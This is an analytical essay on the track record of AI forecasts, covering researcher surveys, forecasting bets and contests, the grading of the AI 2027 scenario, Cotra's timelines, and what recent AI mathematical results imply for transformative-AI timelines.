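In 2016 David seems unbiased and accurate to within two years. In 2022 every forecast he makes is off by at least four years, and one is about something that has already happened. He knew equally little both times, but the tasks in the survey happened to be about seven years away in 2016, and by 2022 they no longer were.

Surveyed researchers did somewhat better than forecasters who always predict that a milestone is the same number of years away. That habit would have moved their dates six years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, while keeping the same dates would have produced no shift. Alexander found a median shift of three years later, halfway between the two. The average shift was only about one year later, because three dates moved much earlier. The date for proving a publishable mathematical theorem went from 2066 to 2037, for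 matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition from 2051 to 2027, and for writing a best-selling novel from 2046 to 2032. Researchers who only repeated the same number of years would not have made these revisions, so they were paying some attention to what AI could do.

The individual dates in Alexander's tables suggest that "halfway" is an average of two different patterns. Eight milestones went from ten years away to five, so their dates moved by only one year, while five others stayed exactly as far away, so their dates moved by six. Few dates moved by about three years. Many respondents seem to have swapped one round number for a smaller one. In 2016, 15 of the 32 median dates were exactly ten years away. In 2022, 16 were exactly five years away, including those for folding laundry, imitating a Taylor Swift song, winning the Putnam and the poker milestone that AI had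 passed in 2019. This is a crude response to progress, and it is hard to see how a model of AI would produce the same date for laundry and poker.

### Two wordings, two dates

Researchers give very different dates when asked what is essentially the same question in two ways, which is some of the best evidence that their dates are poorly grounded. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too, since occupations consist of tasks. Yet in 2016 the researchers' date was 2061 for tasks and 2138 for occupations, a gap of 77 years. The gap was 104 years in 2022 and 69 years in 2023.

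Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the question about tasks includes the assumption that nothing seriously disrupts science. Before the question about all occupations, respondents also have to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers could be automated, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may make full automation seem further off. Some respondents may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although they were instructed not to. These explanations could reasonably account for a gap of a few years, but it is much harder to believe that they would lead someone with a settled view of AI progress to change their date by 70 years or more.

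A smaller change in wording also shifts the dates. Half the respondents name the year by which they see a 50% chance of a milestone, and the other half give the probability that it will happen by years AI Impacts has picked. In the 2023 survey, the first wording put a 50% chance of AI being able to do every task 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two, and Grace and colleagues don't know which is more accurate.

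Combining the answers involves more choices. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averages the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that these curves have only two adjustable parameters, so they often can't pass through all three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%. Such errors mostly cancel out in the total, but other decisions matter much more. Adamczewski pooled the answers about tasks with those about occupations, took medians instead of averages, and got a 50% date of 2073, 26 years later than the figure most people quote. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in the pooling and very little in the choice of medians. The researchers also disagreed widely, with a quarter giving less than a 1% chance of full automation by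 2048 and another quarter giving more than 60%.

### The jump of 2023

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* notes that researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task in 45 years in the 2016 survey and in 37 years in the 2022 one, so the expected date barely changed. Then, over what AI Impacts called "an eventful fourteen months", the date came forward by 13 years, to 2047. This pattern does not fit Platt's law, under which the date would have stayed the same number of years away.

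ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in those months, so the change could be a sensible reaction to news. The researchers had just watched AI do in three months what they had expected to take years, which gave them reason to reconsider their other forecasts. The change was also too large for the survey's methods to explain. Grace and colleagues found that adding four venues made no notable difference, and even the question wording that produced later dates in 2023 put the milestone closer than the combined 2022 figure had.

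But the dates for the 32 repeated milestones moved earlier by only 1.0 year on average, and 11 of them moved later. If ChatGPT had changed researchers' minds about AI in general, it seems strange that the most distant date moved 13 times as far as the near ones did on average.

Most of this puzzle disappears if each change is measured as a share of the remaining time. Someone who decides that AI is moving faster than they thought should shorten every predicted wait by roughly the same fraction, which takes many more years off a long wait than off a short one.

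| Forecast | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Wait, counted from 2023 | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, 10% chance | 2029 | 2027 | 6 years to 4 | 33% |
| Every task, 50% chance | 2060 | 2047 | 37 years to 24 | 35% |
| Every occupation, 50% chance | 2164 | 2116 | 141 years to 93 | 34% |

The cuts are almost identical, even though different random groups answered the questions about tasks and occupations and gave dates decades apart. The dates are so uncertain that some of this closeness must be luck. The milestones fit less well. By 2023 their 2022 dates were on average about five years away, so the same cut would have brought them forward by a little under two years, but they moved by only about one. Still, the answers changed fairly consistently, as if researchers on the whole had decided that AI was moving about one and a half times as fast as they had thought.

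The trouble is that they had reasons to think so earlier. Between 2016 and 2022 language models went from a minor research topic to GPT-3 and PaLM, while the date for every task moved by one year and the date for every occupation moved 26 years in the wrong direction. Metaculus users brought their main date for general AI sharply forward around April 2022, when Google published its PaLM results, and barely changed it after ChatGPT or GPT-4. AI Impacts ran its 2022 survey a few months after PaLM and still got 2060. (The Metaculus users were hardly a model of steadiness. They had cut about 20 years from their date after GPT-3, and then put most of them back for no obvious reason.)

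Alexander quotes with approval an explanation from Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI at the time. Kokotajlo argued that people often change their dates around a highly publicized event because it gets them to think about the question, and that much of the change comes from the thinking. Many of the people surveyed work on computer vision or robot arms, and may never have considered when machines would outperform humans at everything until AI Impacts asked. If so, the jump was a rational response to ChatGPT by people who hadn't had much of a model before it.

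It is less clear whether they have one now. AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 researchers in December 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Not every date seems to have moved earlier. The 2023 respondents thought AI was 27 years from solving a famous open problem in mathematics, which meant about 2050, and Todd gives about 2054 for the 2024 survey.

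The surveys are weak evidence in both directions for someone setting their own timeline. The date moves from 2047 to 2116 when the question mentions jobs, so it is a poor reason to expect a long wait. The milestones beaten in 2022 look more like a sign of ignorance of the subject than of a consistent bias toward late dates, because the same way of answering looked unbiased in 2016. That gives a reader no steady error to correct by subtracting a few years. The cut of a third in 2023 is more informative than the dates, but it was mostly a reaction to ChatGPT and GPT-4, so anyone who has already shortened their timeline because of those systems would count the same news twice by shortening it again.

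## How forecasters who expected fast progress did

If most of the surveyed researchers never had a detailed view of where AI was heading, we can't tell from their errors whether having one would have helped. People who wrote down forecasts based on an explicit view provide a better test. If they foresaw the results, progress was predictable and the other forecasters had the wrong models, but if the results surprised them too, more of the surprise came from AI progress itself.

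The comparison works best when both sides gave probabilities for the same question at about the same time, because the likelihood ratio between their views is then easy to calculate.

### The olympiad bet

In November 2021 two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, looked for a prediction they disagreed on. They chose whether AI would win a gold medal at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put his probability at 8% and Yudkowsky's at 16%. They staked credibility on the result, but no money.

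In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano later confirmed that the answer was yes. The likelihood ratio is 16/8 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to have the better model should now give Yudkowsky a 67% chance. If AI had failed, the ratio would have been 92/84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour, and his chance would have risen only to 52%, because both men had expected AI to fail.

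Even a factor of two may be too large an update. Each forecaster had thought about the question for a few hours, and Christiano was testing an intuition about a field he had never worked in, with almost no trend to extrapolate. When a reader suggested that a sensible update would be closer to 1.05 than 2, Christiano largely agreed.

The medal also depended on which problems the organisers chose. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything a system had solved. Christiano had worried about this in advance. He considered the hardest problem a better test than the medal and gave AI a 4% chance of solving it.

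Yudkowsky also thought the gold medal was unlikely, giving it less than a one-in-five chance, but his estimate was higher than Christiano's and much higher than the 2.3% from the XPT's superforecasters. Some less famous forecasters did better. One reader of Christiano's post said 30%, and a play-money market on the question stood at 58% before a sceptical trader pushed it down to 40%.

Christiano also wrote that he expected a gold medal to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, which doubles the odds from 1:3 to 2:3. So he considered a gold medal about as strong evidence for a shorter timeline as for trusting Yudkowsky over him.

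### The AI Digest survey

One question is weak evidence for choosing between two views. A much larger comparison is possible for 2025, because the website AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people around the start of that year. It recruited them mainly through X and its own newsletter, and they were an unusual group. Most had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, whereas the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey had said 2047. Epoch AI compared the AI Digest group's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

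| Question | Value when the survey opened | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, problems in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
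| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts for the five benchmarks had very different results from those in the other contests. Two were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Many respondents also gave 80% intervals, and on average across the five benchmarks, 81% of those intervals contained the result. The same respondents were overconfident about revenue, where only 58% of their intervals contained the result.

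Some of this accuracy was luck, because the near-perfect 40% came partly from errors that cancelled out. About a third of respondents answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. Their median forecast was well below the eventual result, and the median among later respondents was somewhat above it. Still, LEAP's experts forecast 31% on the same question months later. They had seen a lower starting score, 19%, because o3 scored lower in Epoch AI's own tests than in OpenAI's.

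The revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey gave respondents an old starting figure. But many respondents also expected revenue only to double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling from the correct figure, about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern, and some expected job losses and safety worries to attract far more attention than they did.

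Survey respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than the rest, but their short timelines didn't help them predict the benchmarks of 2025. Respondents with longer timelines did slightly better, with an average accuracy score of +0.059 compared with −0.014, but individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and a gap that small could easily be chance. About four in five people in the "longer" group still expected human-level machines by 2040, so this mostly compares people who expected fast progress with people who expected very fast progress. It is little evidence of how someone who expected such machines in 2070 would have done.

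### The pace of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described month by month how AI might take over programming and then AI research, and become far more capable than people by the end of 2027. Unlike most scenarios, it was specific enough to grade, because it included figures for benchmark scores, company revenue and computing power.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote AI 2027, graded its figures for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They gave each figure a pace, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. OpenAI's valuation, which was $300 billion when the scenario came out, shows roughly how this works. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion about two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI took about six months, until October, so the pace was roughly a third.

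OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the scenario's $18 billion. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 72% to 74.5% by the middle of the year, while the scenario predicted 85%. The length of programming task that AI could handle grew at 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, depending on which curve counts as the prediction. The lower figure comes from the scenario's original graph, which contained an error.

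Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65%. They averaged the predictions within each category and then averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%, depending on whether they used means or medians. Averaging all 15 predictions directly would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. If those seven had been exactly on pace, the other eight would have averaged only about 53%. They preferred to average by category because they thought computing power was a weaker indicator of AI progress than the other measures. That choice is reasonable, but it lowered their estimate by ten points or more.

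One category figure, a pace of just 17% for how much AI speeds up research at AI companies, is hard to interpret. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that it was low mostly because they had changed their minds about the starting point. The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, said in a reply that when they wrote it they had not yet seen a METR study in which AI slowed programmers down. They now think that AI gave about as much help in late 2025 as they had believed it gave in early 2025, so the growth during the year hardly shows when measured from the old starting point.

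By July 2026 the authors had raised their estimate of the overall pace to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%. Some of this increase came from changes in which predictions they graded. According to the update, they had dropped the oldest predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where the SWE-bench miss had been. They had also stopped grading the computing budget of the scenario's leading Chinese company, for lack of data.

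Then, in November, a new estimate suggested that AI progress was ahead of part of the scenario. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level that the scenario didn't reach until five months later. Less than three months before, even the version of their forecasting model that predicted the fastest progress had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

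This is a reversal, since AI's help with research was one of the worst-graded parts of the scenario in February. But it depends heavily on one estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3x to 3x. The low end would imply far less help from AI. Even so, the conclusion that AI 2027 was too fast is less secure than it was in the spring.

### Cotra's forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, came third in the AI Digest survey, but she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had been too optimistic about every benchmark except FrontierMath. Her revenue forecast was $17 billion, little better than the median. Apparently a forecaster could finish near the top while making smaller mistakes of the same kinds as everyone else.

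In January 2026 Cotra published forecasts for the year, including one for the length of software task that AI could complete half the time. This is an easier standard than the 80% success rate that LEAP used. The record was then just under five hours, and continuing the trend since 2019 would have given a little less than 20 by December. Cotra forecast 24 hours, because progress had recently looked faster, and put her 80th percentile at about 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast already looked much too low and raised it to more than 100 hours.

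No measurement had passed 24 hours at that point. METR's estimate for the newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra didn't take this estimate literally, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. She was more impressed that it had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once, with ten months of the year left.

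She had also listed ten achievements for 2026, five that she thought about 80% likely and five about 20% likely, so she expected about five by the end of December. She graded them in mid-August on Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models:

| Area | About 80% likely | By August | About 20% likely | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest olympiad problem of 2026 | Yes | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Unclear, but "beaten in spirit" |
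| Video games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Yes | Match a top player at a complex new game | No |
| Making games | Make a passable visual novel | Probably | Make an excellent text game | No |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Nearly | Make a film of festival quality | No |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | No |

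AI had completed four of the ten tasks, counting the two doubtful successes, with about 60% of the period gone. An even pace would have produced three. Cotra thought that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. AI was clearly ahead in mathematics and roughly on track in logistics. She noted that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. When she published the list, several people she respects had told her it was too optimistic.

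Cotra's best-known model of when transformative AI will arrive had erred in the same direction years earlier. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a review by Scott Alexander, who found that her forecasts of spending and hardware prices had held up well. But she had assumed that better algorithms would make AI about 30% more efficient each year, and the true figure was about 200%. Her estimate came mainly from a paper about one image-recognition task, on which researchers had already made most of the easy improvements. She had said she was least sure of this part of the model. Because the model was explicit, the error was easy to find afterwards.

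### Skill or luck

When hundreds of people make predictions, some will look skilled by chance. If 1,000 people each answer five yes-or-no questions about AI by flipping a coin, about 31 will get all five right. Some of those 31 will have convincing theories of AI to explain their success, even though they were only guessing.

Daniel Kokotajlo is the hardest case for this objection. In 2021, the year of Hypermind's first MATH forecasts, he wrote a scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like* over a weekend. Nardo reviewed it in *Forecasting alpha is running out* (December 2026) and found that its technical predictions had mostly come true. Kokotajlo wrote that text predictors would become chatbots, learn to write notes to themselves while reasoning, and then become agents that act on their own. He also predicted that AI would earn enough by 2023 to pay for training runs costing more than $100 million.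 His political and cultural predictions mostly failed. He had expected widespread, effective AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological versions, including one for Christians.

That is a much better description of the next few years than the 2021 benchmark forecasts would suggest. But the scenario gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio comparing Kokotajlo with Hypermind's forecasters. Nardo, who writes of "our track record", is also a sympathetic judge, and people remember this scenario because it did well.

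A second success is much harder to dismiss as luck. Suppose that one commentator in a hundred has a good model of AI, and that a commentator with a good model has a 50% chance of writing a scenario that mostly comes true, compared with 5% for the others. One success raises the chance that a commentator has a good model from 1% to about 9%, and a second, independent success raises it to about 50%.

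*AI 2027* is something like a second success for Kokotajlo, although he is one of its graders and much of what it predicts is still in the future. He also came 41st of 413 in the AI Digest survey. Two colleagues, Jonas Vollmer and Thomas Larsen, came 10th and 16th, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Three people picked at random would all finish in the top 41 only about once in a thousand tries. Those odds overstate the evidence, because the three work together and probably think alike, and because their colleague Eli Lifland chose the scoring method and resolved the questions. Lifland kept his own forecasts anonymous for that reason.

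Their ranks are still hard to explain by luck or by a general tendency to predict fast progress. Each of the three did worst on a benchmark where he had predicted too much progress. They gained most on Cybench, which rose faster than the median respondent expected, and on public concern, which rose more slowly. They were good at telling which things would move quickly, and someone who raised every forecast would have done badly on at least two of the survey's questions.

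### Between the boldest forecasts and the rest

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures, while most forecasts in the contests were too slow. The authors' own probabilities make this overshoot less of a failure. They considered 2027 the most likely year for the key events, but their median dates were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander, a co-author, suggested reading it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. If the authors were well calibrated, progress should be slower than the scenario four times in five.

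Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period, even though it was too fast. He finds that the leaders of AI companies were also slightly too fast, and that what they predicted for six months ahead usually took six to 18 months. Forecasts that were too slow sometimes missed by far more. LEAP's median expert expected a FrontierMath score of 75% at the end of 2030, more than five years after the survey, and AI passed it in about a year. Graded like *AI 2027*, that forecast would get a pace of around 5. It is one of the panel's worst misses, and the official score may turn out lower, but none of the graded predictions in *AI 2027* was off by such a large factor.

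Other bold forecasts have had mixed results. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the eight main predictions of a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It rates three as on track, four as unresolved or too early to judge, and one as clearly wrong, the prediction that openly available models would fade.

Forecasters who expected fast progress still underestimated some things. In the AI 2027 scenario, the leading AI company has revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at about $65 billion. The AI Digest respondents also forecast far too little revenue. Outside technology, change often came later than in the scenario. China had not merged its leading AI projects by mid-2026, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* names public attention to AI as the scenario's biggest error.

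AI beat benchmark forecasts mostly in 2025. That year, forecasters who expected fast progress were about right on average, and several of the best of them were a little too high. The pace was therefore foreseeable, so the slower forecasts for that period are more evidence of poor forecasting than of surprisingly fast progress. In 2026 the forecasters who expected fast progress began to underestimate AI too, including Cotra in March and the AI Futures Project in November. They read each other's work and rely on the same METR measurements, so their errors are not independent. AI Digest's second survey will provide a broader test once its questions for 2026 close at the end of December.

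Ana should learn more about AI from these recent misses than from another low forecast by a panel that usually predicts too little progress. The forecasters who missed had predicted slightly too much progress a year earlier, so they would rarely predict too little now unless AI progress had sped up.

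## Whether the lesson carries over to transformative AI

Few people would care about a missed MATH forecast if it had no bearing on when transformative AI will arrive. To get from the forecast to the arrival date, a person has to accept four premises:

1. Forecasters are too slow about AI in general, and not only about test scores.
2. Progress on tests brings transformative AI nearer.
3. Timelines come from the same way of thinking that failed on the tests.
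4. People have not already corrected their timelines.

Any of these can be partly true, which weakens the conclusion but doesn't refute it. Suppose someone expects transformative AI in 20 years, because AI will take ten years to gain the abilities that tests measure and the economy will take another ten to reorganise around them. If AI gains those abilities twice as fast as expected, the wait falls to 15 years rather than ten.

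### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

The XPT's organisers tested whether people who forecast the near future well also hold distinctive views about the distant future. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, they scored participants on the 38 questions with known answers, sorted them into four groups by accuracy, and compared the groups' estimates of risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

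If forecasters' short-run accuracy is unrelated to their long-run views, a bad guess about the MATH benchmark seems to be no reason to doubt the same forecaster's timeline for transformative AI. Someone who wants to dismiss the beaten forecasts could make this argument.

But a correlation only measures how differences between people are related, so it can't show a mistake they all make. If every participant underestimated the pace of AI by half, both on next year's tests and over the rest of the century, all their long-run forecasts would need the same correction, yet the correlation could still be zero.

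The accuracy scores were also a poor measure of skill. The most and least accurate types of participant differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, and many of the questions were about topics like hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. Such noise shrinks correlations. If only 20% of the variation in scores reflected real differences in skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and long-run views would show up as 0.3 × √0.2, or about 0.13. With 169 people, chance could easily produce a correlation that small.

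The long-run questions in this comparison were about catastrophes, and a person can expect transformative AI in 2032 and still think it will probably turn out well. The XPT result is a good reason not to use accuracy on the first 38 questions to choose whose long-run forecasts to trust, but it is very little evidence about whether forecasters as a group expect transformative AI too late.

Another XPT question comes closer to a timeline. Participants estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Superforecasters put it at 1% and experts at 9%. The superforecasters had also underestimated test scores by more than the experts had, so the group that was less accurate on tests is more sceptical about AGI, as the argument predicts. But this compares only two groups, and the experts' greater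 optimism made them less accurate about carbon capture.

### Predictions that came too early

People were predicting general AI long before there were benchmarks like MATH, and the most famous of their errors were in the opposite direction. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. (Minsky later said that the magazine had misquoted him.)

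Famous failures are a biased sample, so Armstrong and Sotala collected 257 predictions about AI for *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and more than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' dates were similar to non-experts', and recent predictions resembled those that had already failed.

Simon's mistake is a reason to be wary of shortening timelines because of test scores. He and his colleagues had written a program, Logic Theorist, that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. He had seen a machine do something that only clever people could do, and he expected machines to do the other things people can do soon after. Someone who concludes from results on MATH or the olympiad that transformative AI is near is making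 a similar inference.

Progress on hard intellectual problems is better evidence now than it was in Simon's time that machines will be able to do most jobs. Logic Theorist could only prove theorems in logic, while the models that do well on mathematics tests also write software and answer medical questions. Simon also had no series of measurements to extrapolate. Still, his example shows that progress on hard intellectual problems can continue for decades without producing a machine that can do most jobs.

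People still predict some AI advances too early. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and grades it mostly false. Murphy and colleagues note that the leaders of AI companies had predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and 2026 is almost over.

The evidence therefore suggests that some forecasters, but not all, underestimate how fast AI will progress. Panels of superforecasters and experts have often predicted that language models would gain abilities later than they did. AI's founders expected general AI far too early, and some company leaders probably do now. Someone who takes their timeline from a panel has more reason to move it earlier than someone who takes it from a chief executive.

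### How people arrive at a timeline

Cotra's "biological anchors" model, the most influential timeline of the early 2020s, is the best evidence that timelines and test forecasts share a flaw. Cotra used the human brain to estimate how much computing power it would take to train human-level AI, then estimated when someone could afford that much. Test scores played almost no part in the model. It centred on the 2050s, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that this date no longer seems plausible, although most of Cotra's assumptions held up better than her critics' did.

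The assumption that failed was about better methods, and the MATH forecasts were wrong for much the same reason. The same mistake about methods can therefore distort both a forecast of test scores and a timeline for transformative AI, even if the timeline doesn't refer to any test.

Many other timelines have no such connection. The dates in the AI Impacts surveys shifted by decades depending on how the question was worded, so the researchers' errors about ChatGPT are a poor guide to how far to move those dates.

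Some people also disregard test scores on purpose. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, gave 2040 as his median date for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI builds better AI, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Eli Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project concluded in the same month that an intelligence explosion looked likely in 2027.

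These two men could expect the same benchmark scores next year and still be more than a decade apart in their forecasts for full automation. One reason is that they disagree about whether AI will speed up AI research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both think full automation is 14 years away at today's pace. If the pace stays constant, it arrives in late 2040. If AI's help doubles the pace every year, the same progress takes about three and a half years, and automation arrives in spring 2030. But after the first six months, the faster path is only about five weeks ahead of the slower one, which is too small a difference for any benchmark to show.

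They can also disagree about how much progress is still needed. Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that a researcher's job takes many skills besides abstract reasoning. They think by the time AI can do all of that job, it will already have taken over a lot of other work. On this view, reasoning tests measure a fairly small part of what automation requires. Lifland gives programming and research skills more weight, because AI with them could help develop whatever is missing.

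If Erdil and Lifland both expected a score, it doesn't favor either of their views, even if a panel of superforecasters missed it badly. To choose between their views, an observer needs evidence about AI's effect on research or its ability to do whole jobs.

### Impressive models and useful ones

Patel, who interviews many AI researchers on his podcast, wrote in *Thoughts on AI progress* (December 2025) that models were becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines had predicted, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines had predicted. He attributed much of this gap between scores and usefulness to models' inability to learn on the job. A new employee picks up a company's habits and learns from mistakes over several months, while a model starts again with each task.

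A useful AI capability can take years to spread. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster compares AI's capabilities to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. His example is self-driving taxis, which have to expand city by city and satisfy one regulator after another. LEAP estimates that they provided only about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024.

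Medicine is slower still. Between 2011 and 2020, a successful drug took 10.5 years on average from its first human trials to US approval. At that speed, a drug discovered by AI today that went straight into trials would reach patients in about 2037. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in only 5% of the revenue from newly approved drugs in 2030, and 25% in 2040.

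These delays in adoption postpone transformative AI, which has to change the economy and society to count as transformative. They are irrelevant to forecasts of when AI will be able to do any job, since such AI might exist for years before most employers use it.

One reply to Patel is that customers don't pay for models that are merely impressive. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026. If that revenue tripled every year, which would be slower growth than in 2025, it would reach $2.7 trillion in mid-2029 and $8.1 trillion, about a quarter of the present US economy, in mid-2030. At that rate, AI could still look economically minor three or four years before it became enormous.

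So far, though, AI's measured effects on the economy are small. A hundred billion dollars is about a third of 1% of US GDP, and some of it comes from customers in other countries. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. Those are effects of investing in AI, and Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from using it "debatable and not large". Murphy and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 that found little effect on total employment, and some evidence that entry-level hiring has fallen significantly in the occupations most exposed to AI.

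These small effects are weak evidence against short timelines, because people who expected fast progress, including Todd, mostly predicted them too. The economic evidence will become more informative around 2028 or 2029, when the two sides' forecasts diverge widely.

### From exam problems to unsolved ones

Mathematics is one of the few fields where we can already check whether progress on exams led to something harder. In 2025 a sceptic could accept that AI had won gold at the olympiad and still doubt that it could do research. One mathematician on the LEAP panel argued that olympiad problems take gifted teenagers an afternoon and can be solved with known techniques, whereas the Millennium Prize Problems can take entire careers. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one.

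AI moved from exams to research very quickly. High-school mathematics still challenged AI in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which introduces a benchmark of unsolved problems. In May 2026, an OpenAI model settled the unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem in geometry.

Then, on September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that it can. The Clay Institute states the problem in four versions, and the proof establishes the two that amount to a disproof, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

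OpenAI had set an unreleased model to work on all six open Millennium problems. As many as 10,000 copies worked at once, exchanging messages, and found the proof after about 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars. Another model then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the proof the most important yet by an AI model, by a significant margin.

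It held that position for ten weeks. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, probably more than people have ever written in that language. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. Alpöge did a good deal of the thinking himself. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

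Forecasters had expected to wait much longer for a result like either of these, but they were answering different questions.

| Forecaster | What counts | Forecast | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2024 | A leading lab could solve a famous open problem within a year if it chose | Median about 2054 | Yes |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially helps, and the Clay Institute reports it | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Yes in substance, but perhaps not yet under the rules |
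| Todd | AI solves a Millennium problem | 7% by the end of 2027 | Yes |
| Metaculus (2024), 17 forecasters | AI solves one independently, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Median December 2035 | Only once a journal publishes it |

LEAP's rules leave some room for disagreement. If people solve a problem with AI's help, the help counts as substantial only if most of a panel of five mathematicians agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that people probably couldn't have produced it without AI.

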